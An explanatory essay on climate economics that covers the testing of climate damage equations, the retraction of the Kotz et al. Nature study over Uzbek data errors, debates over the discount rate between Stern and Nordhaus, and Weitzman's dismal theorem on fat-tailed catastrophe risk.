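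One of the five temperature options left temperature out. The data covered 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. For the main test, the researchers estimated each equation on about twenty years of data, predicted each country's growth over the next five years, and repeated this with later periods. They also predicted earlier years from later ones and tested the equations on randomly chosen fifths of the data. They then used a statistical procedure to eliminate the equations that predicted significantly worse than the others.

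Testing eliminated many of the equations. In the tests that ran forward or backward in time, equations with a separate trend for each country did worse than those without, because the trends had fitted the training years too closely. The equation that Burke's team preferred included country trends. Its typical error in the main test was 6.1 percentage points of annual growth, slightly worse than guessing average growth every time. The equations without country trends had errors of 5.0 to 5.4 points. Among these, changing or removing the temperature terms altered the error by less than 1%.

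The remaining equations still gave very different estimates for 2100. The 95% interval ran from a loss of 84% of world output to a gain of 359% for equations in which temperature affects economic growth, and from a loss of 8.5% to a gain of 1.8% for those in which it affects only the level of output.

The narrower interval partly reflects an assumption, because an equation in which losses cannot accumulate will rarely produce a huge loss. Some independent evidence does favor this interval. Most of the surviving equations were level equations, and the rebound after hot years also suggests that losses do not accumulate.

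Equations without temperature performed well in the test, but this is limited evidence against climate damage. The test scored predictions of growth, and weather explains only a small part of growth, so a real effect could easily be too small to detect among errors of 5 percentage points. Newell and colleagues did find that heat reduced output in poor countries and in agriculture. Their test shows that fifty years of data cannot identify the right equation, even when the candidates lead to very different projections.

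### The Kotz study and its retraction

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, applied the statistical method to more than 1,600 regions within countries in *The economic commitment of climate change* (*Nature*, April 2024). They included daily variations and extremes of weather, and they estimated how long the effects on growth last rather than assuming it. They projected that within 26 years, whatever happened to emissions, world income would be 19% lower than without further climate change, with a likely range of 11% to 29%. That loss was $38 trillion a year, about six times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C. By 2100 the projected loss reached 62%.

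The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, soon built the new damage function into the fifth edition of its long-term climate scenarios. Banks and supervisors use these scenarios to explore their exposure to climate risk. In a later statement, NGFS (2025) said it had valued the function because it covered a wider range of climate variables and treated effects on growth as neither brief nor permanent. NGFS had also warned in its documentation that the function had limitations, such as omitting sea-level rise, tipping points and future adaptation.

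*Nature* published two critiques in August 2025. In the first, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang (a co-author of the 2015 study) reported that the results depended heavily on data from Uzbekistan. When they removed that country, the projected loss in 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, close to earlier estimates.

The Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999 were wrong. According to the Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the original figures had been converted into local currency using market exchange rates instead of purchasing power. The figures from 2000 onward came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency, so output appeared to jump between 1999 and 2000. A single country can matter this much because standard regression methods minimize squared errors, so an observation ten times as far from the line as another counts a hundred times as much.

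Christof Schötz, who also works at the Potsdam Institute, wrote the second critique. He argued that the study understated its uncertainty by treating regions as more independent than they are. For example, a recession that hits twenty neighboring regions does not provide twenty separate pieces of evidence. Schötz argued that the results were no longer statistically significant after a proper correction.

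By then, Kotz and colleagues had posted a revised analysis. They corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth figures that spanned a change of data source, and added another control for trends unrelated to climate. They also allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The median estimated loss by mid-century fell from 18.8% to 17.4%, and the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. The Potsdam Institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) reports that the estimated annual loss fell from $38 trillion to $32 trillion, which is about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C.

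The small change in the median does not prove the data error was harmless, because the team changed the data and the statistical model at the same time. *Nature* decided the changes were too substantial for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says the team will submit a new version for peer review. No new version had appeared by early December 2026.

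The authors accepted most of the criticism but defended their broader conclusions. In a press statement, the Potsdam Institute (2025) listed three conclusions that it considered consistent with other research: climate change substantially reduces productivity, the loss exceeds the cost of ambitious emission cuts, and the countries that suffer most are already the poorest and have contributed least to climate change. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved his objection, because distant regions can also be correlated if they belong to the same economic zone. The authors replied that the correlations weaken with distance, and they had also published results with a 1,000 km limit and with regions grouped by country.

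*Climate economics isn't broken*, from the EDHEC Climate Institute at a French business school, reports that the institute's own projections, which used different data, agreed with the Kotz study in sign and order of magnitude. That makes it less likely that the Uzbek error created the whole effect. But losses could still be half or twice as large as the study estimated, a difference that would matter a great deal to a bank or a government.

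NGFS told users to keep the retraction in mind and promised a new method for the scenarios due at the end of 2026. It also set up an independent scientific advisory committee.

### Larger and smaller estimates

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) gives the highest prominent estimate. It relates output to a different measure of heat, the average temperature of the whole world, including the oceans. Bilal and Känzig objected that the usual method removes whatever all countries share in a given year. If a hot year for the whole planet brings droughts and storms everywhere, the method removes that harm as well.

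In one study's data for 1960 to 2019, an unexpected rise of 1 °C in global temperature reduced world output per person by 14% after six years, with a 95% interval of 6% to 22%. Because the extra warmth partly faded over that time, the study estimated the effect of a permanent rise by dividing the cumulative loss of output by the cumulative change in temperature, which gave about 22%. A growth model based on these results projects a 53% loss by 2100 if warming reaches 3 °C, and a social cost of carbon above $1,200 per ton. When the study applied the same approach to each country's own temperature, a permanent rise of 1 °C reduced output by only about 3%.

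The drawback of using global temperature is that the world has only one average a year, so researchers can no longer subtract worldwide events and might mistake the effect of an oil crisis for that of heat. Bilal and Känzig added controls for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and their results hardly changed. Kopits and colleagues still left the study out of their comparison because its method makes such influences harder to rule out. The estimated loss also rose from 12% per degree in an earlier version of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* to more than 20% in the January 2026 revision. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2026.

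Bilal and Känzig's result also implies that world output per person would already be more than 20% higher without the warming since 1960. Other economists can examine this claim now. Bilal and Känzig argue that nobody noticed the loss because it came in small steps, hidden by ordinary fluctuations.

| Source | Place and conditions | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | World, 3 °C | 3.1% |
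| Howard and Sterner, as used in DICE-2023 | World, 3 °C | 9% |
| Newell and colleagues, best level equations | World in 2100, 4.3 °C | 8.5% loss to 1.8% gain |
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel | World in 2100, 4.3 °C | 23% |
| Kotz and colleagues, revised | World around 2050 | 17% (6–31%) |
| Bilal and Känzig | World in 2100, 3 °C | 53% (29–77%) |
| Kopits and colleagues | United States in 2100 | 0.4–3.4% |

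The rows measure somewhat different things. For example, DICE includes some harms that have no market price, while the statistical estimates cover only output. But for the world at 3 °C, the highest figure is about seventeen times the lowest, even though largely the same historical record was available for both.

Researchers are still finding smaller biases. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, November 2026) reported that projections usually add the same annual warming to every day of the year, although summers and winters warm by different amounts. Accounting for this difference increased projected mid-century damage by about 16%.

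### Errors an audit can find

Open data make an audit possible but don't ensure that anyone does one. Kotz and colleagues had made their files public, so from the day *Nature* published the paper, anyone could have found the Uzbek error by rerunning the analysis without each country in turn. The error still passed peer review and stood for almost sixteen months, during which central banks adopted the result. The current release, *Data and code for "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2025), contains what a reader needs to repeat the revised analysis. Tol's missing minus signs were even easier to find, since a reader had only to compare the survey with the original papers, but five years passed before he corrected them.

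An audit can also expose a questionable choice without showing whether it was right. Schötz and the Potsdam team had the same data but disagreed about which regions were independent. Newell and colleagues tested equations on years that had not been used to fit them. They could reject equations with country trends this way, but they could not choose between level and growth effects.

Checking the data and code would not reveal every error. Bilal and Känzig say that their projections, like earlier ones, depend on two assumptions. The relationship between temperature and output must hold beyond the temperatures on record, and it must be the same for permanent, expected warming as for temporary, unexpected warming. But people might adapt to a change they expect, or the damage might accelerate past some threshold. Burke's team compared the earlier and later halves of their data for signs of adaptation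 and found no significant change in the response to heat. Newell and colleagues found none either. However, the world warmed by only about 1 °C between 1960 and 2019, and over that range even perfect data would fit curves A and B almost equally well.

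## Discounting: how the value of distant harm is set

Economists who agree about the damage in every future year can still disagree widely about the social cost of carbon, because it is a present value and they may use different discount rates. In the working paper on DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus calculated it for 2020 at five constant rates:

| Discount rate | Social cost of carbon ($ per ton) |
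|---|---|
| 5% | 33 |
| 4% | 51 |
| 3% | 87 |
| 2% | 170 |
| 1% | 429 |

The last figure is thirteen times the first, although every row uses the same climate equations and damage function. The first Trump administration raised the discount rate from 3% to 7%, which reduced the social cost of carbon by a factor of seven in the model it used, as Nesje, Drupp and colleagues noted in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023).

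### The Ramsey rule

Most economists start from a rule named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who published the theory behind it in 1928. The rule compares an extra dollar of consumption t years from now with an extra dollar today:

1. Economists usually assume that the worth of an extra dollar falls as a person's yearly consumption c rises, in proportion to c^(−η). If η is 1, the dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.
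2. If consumption per person grows at the rate g, it will be e^(gt) times as large after t years. The worth of an extra dollar therefore shrinks by a factor of e^(−ηgt).
3. Some people also give less weight to well-being simply because it comes later. The rate of this impatience is δ, the "pure rate of time preference", and it shrinks the weight by a factor of e^(−δt).
4. Multiplying the two factors gives e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so the value of a future dollar shrinks each year at the rate

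r = δ + ηg

People can also invest a dollar instead of consuming it. They would gain by saving more if capital earned more than δ + ηg, and by saving less if it earned less. In an economy that saves the ideal amount, r therefore equals the return on capital, which economists can look up.

Millner and McDermott applied the rule to $100 of climate damage 100 years from now, with δ = 1% and η = 2:

- If growth is 1% a year, r is 1% + 2 × 1% = 3%, and the damage is worth $100 × e^(−3), or about $5, today.
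- If growth is 2% a year, r is 1% + 2 × 2% = 5%, and the damage is worth $100 × e^(−5), or about $0.70.

Impatience alone would reduce the $100 only to $37. The rest of the reduction comes from growth, and changing the growth rate by one percentage point changes the result by a factor of more than seven. Millner and McDermott observe that ηg is usually the larger part of the discount rate.

Critics of discounting often overlook ηg, which reflects the idea that losing $100 matters less to someone who has $100,000 than to someone who has $10,000. *Economissing the point* (2026), an opinion piece in Village Magazine, describes the discount rate as a way to devalue "the suffering of all future generations," which is a fair description of δ but not of ηg. The weakness of ηg is that g is an average. If the people whom climate change harms in 2126 are still poor, the growth of world consumption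 per person is a weak guide to how much they would miss the money.

Growth also increases the damage, because DICE treats damage as a share of output. When η is 1 and population is constant, each extra 1% of output adds 1% to the damage in dollars and reduces the value of each dollar by 1%. These effects cancel, so only δ discounts future damage.

### Stern against Nordhaus

In October 2006 the British government published the Stern Review, a study led by the economist Nicholas Stern. It estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output a year, "now and forever," and perhaps 20% or more. It called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions, whereas Nordhaus's models had recommended modest cuts at first and larger ones later. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) traced most of the difference to the discount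 rate.

Both sides used the Ramsey rule with η set to 1, so they disagreed only about δ. The Review argued that a person's well-being matters equally whenever that person lives, and that the only good reason to discount it is that the person may never exist. It set δ at 0.1% a year to allow for human extinction, which implies a roughly 10% chance of extinction over a century. With growth of 1.3% a year, r is 1.4%.

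Nordhaus treated climate policy as one investment among many, whose return had to compete with the returns on the others. On this view, δ can be calculated from market data. If capital earns 5% and consumption per person grows by 2%, then 5% = δ + 1 × 2%, and δ is 3%. DICE started δ at 3% and lowered it to about 1% over 300 years.

Nordhaus then ran DICE with the Review's δ and changed nothing else. The prices below are per ton of carbon, equivalent to about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide.

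| Run | δ | η | Best carbon price in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE as it was | 3%, falling slowly | 1 | $17.12 |
| With the Review's δ | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| With the Review's δ and a higher η | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 |

Changing δ alone raised the price ninefold. The Review's own figure, $311, was still about twice as high, and Nordhaus could not explain the gap because the Review had used a different model, PAGE. The economist Partha Dasgupta (2006) also concluded that the Review's call for strong, immediate action came from its assumptions about fairness between generations rather than from new facts about the climate.

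In the last run, Nordhaus kept the Review's δ but raised η until the model again matched market returns and saving. The carbon price fell almost to its original level. So agreeing on whether it is fair to discount future well-being would not determine the carbon price, because someone who doesn't discount it at all can still recommend a low price if they think extra money will matter much less to the richer people of the future.

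The best argument for Nordhaus's side is that the money could be invested instead. A dollar invested at 5%, compounded continuously, grows to $148 in a century. Spending that dollar to prevent $100 of damage a century from now would leave future people $48 worse off, however much weight one gives them. The argument assumes that somebody invests the dollar and leaves the proceeds alone for a hundred years.

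Nordhaus also applied the Review's assumptions to other decisions and got results that looked strange. In the second run, the world nearly doubles its net saving rate and cuts consumption by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year. People who consume $7,600 a year on average make this sacrifice for people in 2200 who will consume $94,000, or $81,000 after severe climate damage. In another example, scientists discover that a "wrinkle" in the climate will reduce output by 0.01% from 2200 onward. Nordhaus calculated that the Review's assumptions would justify spending 15% of a year's world consumption now to prevent it. The Ramsey rule with a constant population still gives about 8%.

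Stern's defenders can reply that markets offer more than one rate of return. The 5% return on capital includes a reward for taking risks. Government bonds are safer, and *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) cites an average worldwide return on them of 1.8% a year after inflation since 1900. Using 1.8% instead of 5% in Nordhaus's calculation gives a δ of −0.2%, which is lower than Stern's. Nordhaus acknowledged that a realistic analysis would have to account for taxes and risk, but he set both aside.

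The right market rate depends partly on which futures climate policy helps most. If it helps most in futures that are poor anyway, it works like insurance and should be discounted at a low rate. If it helps most in rich futures, where there is more output to protect, the rate should be closer to the return on capital. Drupp and colleagues report little agreement on how large such adjustments should be.

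Market returns also reflect the choices of particular people. *Discounting Nordhaus*, which starts from classical growth theory, argues that inferring δ and η from the return on capital attributes the preferences of capital owners to society as a whole. People not yet born have no influence on these prices. Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, complained that critics had overlooked problems with market information and paid too little attention to the size of the potential damage. Size matters because the Ramsey rule applies to small losses on a given growth path, whereas damage large enough to slow growth would lower g and therefore r.

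If η is raised to 2.25, an extra dollar is worth 178 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, whether the two people are both alive today or live in different centuries. Anyone who uses this value to justify a low carbon price should also favor enormous transfers from rich countries to poor ones now. Nordhaus showed that the Review's assumptions have consequences few people would accept elsewhere, but so does his alternative, and there is no single market rate that would settle the matter.

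### What economists and philosophers recommend

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues contacted 627 economists who had published on discounting, and 185 gave numerical answers. The researchers asked what discount rate a government should use for a global project with effects over more than a hundred years, after adjusting costs and benefits for risk. Answers ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. About 77% of respondents found 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%.

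Of the surveyed economists, 58% found Stern's 1.4% acceptable, and 31% accepted the 4.5% that Nordhaus used in later work. The comparison is a little unfair to Nordhaus, because the survey asked for a risk-free rate and his is based on the return on capital, which is not risk-free. Using the economists' median rate of 2% in DICE raises the social cost of carbon to nearly three times the working paper's baseline figure of $61.

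The economists agreed much less about δ. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5%, the mean 1.1% and the highest 8%. Drupp and colleagues also calculated δ + ηg from each economist's own numbers. The result equaled the rate that the same economist recommended in only 36 cases, and on average it was 1.2 percentage points higher. Many of the economists had deliberately departed from the simple rule, for example to allow for uncertainty or the growing scarcity of nature.

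Nesje and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers in 2016 and 2017. They found 46 with relevant expertise, but only 29 replied and only 11 recommended a rate. The mean recommended rate was 2.27%, the same as the economists', and all but one of the philosophers accepted 2%. Eleven answers are weak evidence that the two professions agree. The philosophers who declined to give a number may also disagree most, since several objected to the whole framework for leaving out rights and duties toward future people.

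The philosophers who did answer reached their rate by another route. Their median δ was lower than the economists', at 0.075%, and their median η was higher, at 1.25 instead of 1. In an updated version of DICE, these two pairs of values gave a social cost of carbon of $219 for the philosophers and $227 for the economists. The Ramsey rule explains why the figures are so close. With growth of 1.6% a year, the economists' median forecast:

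philosophers: 0.075% + 1.25 × 1.6% = 2.1%

economists: 0.5% + 1 × 1.6% = 2.1%

### Why the rate may fall with time

These sums use a single growth rate, but nobody knows how fast the world will grow over the next century. Suppose that growth is equally likely to be 1% or 2% a year forever. With δ = 1% and η = 2, as in the example above, r is then either 3% or 5%. The expected value of a future $100 loss is the average of its two present values:

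| Years ahead | Value at 3% | Value at 5% | Average | Single rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $74 | $61 | $67 | 3.95% |
| 100 | $4.98 | $0.67 | $2.83 | 3.57% |
| 200 | $0.25 | $0.005 | $0.13 | 3.34% |

Over ten years, the equivalent rate is close to 4%, the midpoint. Over two hundred years, the loss is worth almost nothing if growth is fast, so nearly all of the average comes from the slow-growth case, and the rate falls toward 3%. The same arithmetic applies to uncertainty about future interest rates. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was skeptical of Stern's very low rate but argued that economists were much less sure than they seemed about which interest rate to use.

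The rate falls over time only if the uncertainty is about something lasting. If growth instead varies at random around a known average, with no link between one year and the next, good and bad years largely offset each other. Drupp and colleagues give the rule for this case, where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth:

r = δ + ηg − ½ × η × (η + 1) × σ²

With η = 2 and σ = 3.6%, a standard estimate, the correction is about 0.4 percentage points at every horizon. A chance of deep depressions would lower the rate further, and a chance of catastrophe can outweigh discounting, as the next section explains. A loss that is a share of output rather than a fixed $100 has an offsetting effect, because it is smaller in the slow-growth future that dominates the average.

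The discount rate in DICE-2023 also falls over time, but simply because growth in consumption per person slows. Between 2020 and 2100 the rate falls from 4.5% to 3.4%, which under the Ramsey rule corresponds to growth slowing from about 2.3% to 1.6% a year. The working paper's equations for discounting have no term for uncertainty. In that paper, Barrage and Nordhaus lowered δ from 1.5% to 1% and raised η from 1.45 to 1.5 because market interest rates had declined. This reduced the average discount rate for 2020 to 2100 from 4.2% to 3.9%.

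### Which inputs can turn out to be wrong

The growth rate is a forecast, and by 2126 economists will be able to check it against how fast consumption grew. The record so far gives little reason to trust anyone's figure, since the growth model in DICE failed most of its thirty-year tests. δ and η can't be tested this way when they are ethical choices, so nothing that happens by 2126 could show that Stern was wrong to count everyone's well-being equally.

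When a modeler sets the same two numbers from market data, they become factual claims. Barrage and Nordhaus chose them to match observed interest rates and returns, and compared their approach to that of a marine biologist who makes no moral judgment about what whales eat. An economist can test whether people save and invest as the Ramsey rule implies, and one economist in the surveys saw no empirical evidence that the rule describes behavior. Even if people followed the rule, that would not show that governments ought to weigh the future this way. Yet ranking policies with DICE means using the numbers to set how much the future should count.

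A δ chosen on ethical grounds can still depend on a forecast. The Stern Review set δ at 0.1% to allow for the chance of extinction, so someone who shares Stern's ethics but expects a safer or more dangerous century should choose a different number.

The distinction also affects how to combine experts' answers. In a survey that Martin Weitzman published in 2001, more than 2,000 economists proposed discount rates between −3% and 27%. Weitzman averaged the resulting present values as if each economist had an equal chance of being right, which produced a rate that falls with time. Drupp and colleagues point out that the correct weights depend on whether the experts disagree about forecasts or about values. Averaging is a sensible way to handle doubt about whether growth will be 1% or 2%, since later data may show that one forecast was right. But when one economist sets δ at 0% and another at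 3% on ethical grounds, the average is a political compromise, because there is no unknown fact to estimate.

Someone who sees only the figure of 2% can't tell which inputs produced it, or how to revise it if growth changes. The median philosopher's and the median economist's inputs give the same r when growth is 1.7% a year. But three of the economists expected growth to be negative, and one of the philosophers guessed it would be between −2% and 2%. If growth stopped, the philosophers' rate would fall to 0.075% and the economists' to 0.5%. Damage of $100 a century from now would then count as $93 today at the philosophers' rate and $61 at the economists'.

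## Fat tails: when rare catastrophes decide the answer

Discounting for growth assumes that people in the future will be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. But a climate catastrophe could leave them much poorer, and then the dollar would matter far more. Even an unlikely catastrophe could account for most of the dollar's average value across all possible futures, if it made the dollar valuable enough. Whether it dominates the average depends on how quickly probability shrinks as outcomes get worse.

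### Thin tails and fat tails

The middle of a distribution is weak evidence about its extremes. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) compared two probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He set both to give a 50% chance of at least 3 °C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5 °C, roughly in line with the IPCC's 2007 report.

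| Climate sensitivity of at least | Chance on the thin-tailed curve | Chance on the fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5 °C | 15% | 15% |
| 6 °C | 2% | 6% |
| 10 °C | 0.00007% | 1.4% |
| 12 °C | 0.00000003% | 0.8% |

The thin-tailed curve is a bell curve, on which the chance falls faster and faster as the temperature rises. The fat-tailed curve is a power law, on which doubling the temperature divides the chance by about eight, whether from 3 to 6 °C or from 6 to 12 °C. At 10 °C the curves differ by a factor of 20,000, but a scientist who knew only the first two rows of the table could not choose between them.

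There is a physical reason to suspect a fat tail here. Warming melts ice and exposes darker water, which absorbs more sunlight and causes more warming. If f is the combined strength of such feedbacks, then

climate sensitivity = 1.2 °C / (1 − f)

With f = 0.6, the result is 3 °C. Lowering f by 0.2 reduces it to 2 °C, but raising f by 0.2 doubles it to 6 °C, so even symmetric uncertainty about f produces a long upper tail. Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker published this argument in 2007. Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, pointed out that the argument, taken literally, gives climate sensitivity an infinite variance. The IPCC's 2021 report judged a value between 2 and 5 °C very likely, so the 2007 odds now look too high, but a narrower range does not determine the shape of the tail.

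### The dismal theorem

How much should people give up now to guarantee one more unit of consumption to people about two centuries from now? Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved that under certain conditions the answer has no finite limit. He called this the "dismal theorem." It rests on five assumptions:

1. Risk aversion does not fade away as people become poorer. In the usual case, familiar from the Ramsey rule, an extra unit is worth c^(−η) to someone who consumes c, and this grows without limit as c approaches zero.
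2. Consumption, after subtracting climate damage, can come as close to zero as one likes.
3. The forecaster knows the shape and center of the distribution of future consumption (on a logarithmic scale) but not its spread, s.
4. Before seeing any data, the forecaster has no reason to favor one scale for s over another. The starting probability of each value is then proportional to s^(−k), for some number k.
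5. The forecaster learns about s from a finite number, n, of independent observations.

The mechanism is easiest to follow with a bell curve centered on today's consumption. If the forecaster knew s, the average worth of the extra unit, leaving impatience aside, would be

exp(½ × η² × s²)

With η = 2, the unit is worth 7.4 when s is 1, about 66 million when s is 3, and about 5 × 10²¹ when s is 5. A forecaster who does not know s has to average these figures over every possible value of s, weighted by its probability. Data make large values of s improbable, but their probability falls only as a power of s, roughly s^(−(n + k)), while the worth of the unit grows faster than any power. Beyond some value of s, the worth multiplied by its probability starts to rise, so the average is infinite. Another thousand observations would increase the value of s at which this rise begins, but the average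 would still be infinite.

So a forecaster can get a fat tail from thin-tailed bell curves just by being unsure how wide the curves are. Weitzman called this "structural" uncertainty, but it is parametric in the usual sense, because the forecaster knows the equation and is unsure only about a number in it.

People die if they consume too little, so Weitzman added a floor to consumption to make the answer finite. He based the floor on the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. This is very roughly 100 times a year's consumption, which implies a floor of about 1% of today's consumption when η = 2. He thought the value for a whole civilization should be much higher, and raising it to 1,000 times a year's consumption lowers the floor to 0.1%. People should then be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5%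 chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The same formula gives 33% with a multiple of 100 and 98% with a multiple of 10,000.

### How the floor sets the answer

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, simplified the theorem so that a reader can see the floor at work without any statistical learning. Let future consumption c lie between 0 and 1, where 1 is today's level, with density 1.5 × √c. The chance of ending up below any level f is then f^1.5, which is one in a thousand for a loss of 99% and one in a million for a loss of 99.99%. Let an extra unit of consumption be worth 1/c². If one ignores everything below a floor f, the average worth is

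∫ 1.5 × √c × (1/c²) dc, from f to 1 = 3 × (1/√f − 1)

A floor of 0.01 gives 3 × (10 − 1) = 27, and a floor of 0.0001 gives 3 × (100 − 1) = 297. The table adds a second density, 3c², for comparison.

| Floor | Average worth with density 1.5√c | Average worth with density 3c² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27 | 2.97 |
| 0.0001 | 297 | 3.00 |
| 0.000001 | 2,997 | 3.00 |

In the middle column, about 90% of the 297 comes from futures with a combined probability of one in a thousand. Economists have no record of how often the world loses 99% of its consumption, let alone 99.99%, so they have no data for choosing between the floors.

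With the second density the floor hardly matters, although that density is also a power law. Nordhaus showed that if the density is proportional to c^m and an extra unit is worth c^(−η), the average value is finite only when m + 1 is greater than η. Here η is 2, so the condition fails in the middle column, where m is 0.5, and holds in the last column, where m is 2. A fat tail therefore produces the dismal result only if it is fat relative to people's aversion to risk.

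Simulation can hide the problem. A modeler who drew c a thousand times from the first density would rarely get a value far below 0.01 and would usually report an average in the tens. With a million draws, the average would usually be in the hundreds. Weitzman warned that climate-economy simulations could go wrong in this way because most runs never reach the part of the tail that matters.

### Is ruin infinitely bad?

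Nordhaus objected mainly to the utility function. If an asteroid might hit Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, the usual function implies that society should spend the money however small the chance of a hit, even 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

The infinity also comes from outcomes that have no economic meaning. With η = 2 and n + k = 100, the product of probability and worth keeps shrinking until consumption falls to roughly e^(−50) of today's level. The world now consumes about $100 trillion a year, so that would be far less than one cent a year for the whole world.

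Robert Pindyck of MIT, writing in the same 2011 journal symposium as Weitzman, also argued for an upper limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption. He added that with such a limit, a thin tail can justify more spending on emission cuts than a fat one. Weitzman's figures show how this could happen. If greenhouse gases stabilize at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the chance of at least 5 °C of warming is 25% on the fat-tailed curve and 29% on the thin-tailed one, which has more of its probability at moderately high temperatures. If warming beyond 5 °C did no further harm, the thin-tailed curve would be more worrying.

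Weitzman replied that the infinity was "a side show." Anyone can remove it by capping utility or cutting off the tail, but the finite answer then depends on where the cap or cut is, as the table above shows. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009), he added that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own models, so doubts about it apply to their results too. That is only partly fair, because the function's behavior near zero consumption would affect any attempt to include catastrophes in DICE but doesn't affect a standard run, where consumption never falls that low.

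The choice of function can matter even when losses fall well short of ruin. Weitzman considered 4 °C of warming 150 years from now, with consumption growing by 2% a year and no impatience. He compared two versions, set to give the same loss at today's level of consumption. If warming takes a percentage of consumption, as in DICE, people should give up 0.4% of today's consumption to avoid it. If it instead reduces well-being directly, as a loss of health or wildlife might, they should give up 7.5%.

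### Could losses have a limit?

Another way to remove the infinity is to show that the worst cases cannot happen. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to derive an upper limit on climate sensitivity of about 12 °C. Under the DICE-2023 damage function, 12 °C of warming would still leave half of output. Warming also takes much longer to reach its full extent when sensitivity is high, which limits how much can occur by any given date.

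In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) accepted that physics might limit the temperature but denied that this limits the harm. The critics' damage functions left people with something to consume at any temperature, even one at which blood would boil. If consumption instead falls to zero at a temperature with any chance of occurring, the infinity returns. The DICE-2023 damage function reaches a 100% loss at 17 °C, far outside the range for which Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated it.

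Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he found declines in output per person of more than 50% in 1.1% of country-years. Wars and turmoil in commodity prices were among the main causes of the worst cases. The chance of a country's output falling to a fraction c or less of its earlier level was roughly proportional to c^4.2. Nordhaus concluded that this tail was not fat enough for the dismal theorem, and said that even with an exponent of 3, η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold. That threshold appears to be one too high, because his rule applies to the density, whose exponent is one lower than that of the cumulative chance he estimated. An η of 3 would be enough.

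His conclusion still holds for the whole sample if η is 2. It is less certain for declines of more than 70%, where the exponent was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75. Also, a collapsing country can get food and aid from outside, which the world as a whole cannot.

The forecaster's starting assumption about s can also be disputed. Millner noted that the principle of maximum entropy, another standard way of expressing ignorance, gives a starting distribution that shrinks exponentially, and he thought this would make the final tail thin. In the bell-curve case, the average would still be infinite, because exp(½ × η² × s²) grows faster than the distribution shrinks. Removing the infinity through s requires firm prior knowledge that the spread is not large.

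### What would society pay?

An infinite value for the first unit does not mean that people should give up everything they have. Several economists, including Larry Karp, pointed out that once people today have guaranteed the future some consumption, future consumption can no longer fall to zero, so further units have a finite value. Millner replied that nobody can guarantee consumption in a catastrophe, because cutting emissions only changes the odds.

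He therefore worked out when the expected loss is finite for a policy that changes the odds. Let the density of high temperatures fall as T^(−g) and let damage grow as T^γ. The condition is

g > 1 + γ × (η − 1)

Roe and Baker's feedback argument gives g = 2 for the eventual warming, and Nordhaus used γ = 2. With these values, the expected loss is finite only if η is below 1.5, but Weitzman used 2 in his examples. With a much steeper damage function Weitzman proposed (γ of about 6.7), η would have to be below 1.15.

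Millner judged that only the objection to the utility function held up. Some plausible functions give a finite answer even with a fat tail. But choosing one means deciding how bad a catastrophe is for society, and surveys of what individuals would pay may not settle that. Millner showed that even if every person puts a limit on how bad a catastrophe could be, a standard way of adding up their preferences can give an unlimited total, because the few most risk-averse people dominate it.

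Weitzman roughly estimated how much people should pay to avoid catastrophic warming, based on what they already pay to reduce their risk of death. Americans behave as if a statistical life were worth about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. If greenhouse gases reach the equivalent of 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the fat-tailed curve gives about a one in twenty chance of at least 10 °C of warming. If that much warming is treated as the death of humanity, each person should pay 200/20, or ten years' income, to avoid the risk. He said the calculation had many serious flaws. The figure should be lower because the harm would come centuries later, but higher because it would kill everyone instead of one person.

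### What survives

Weitzman later called the infinite result "absurd," because no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid one ton of carbon dioxide. In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman 2013), he still treated the theorem as a warning to examine the tail, and he accepted Millner's assessment as fair.

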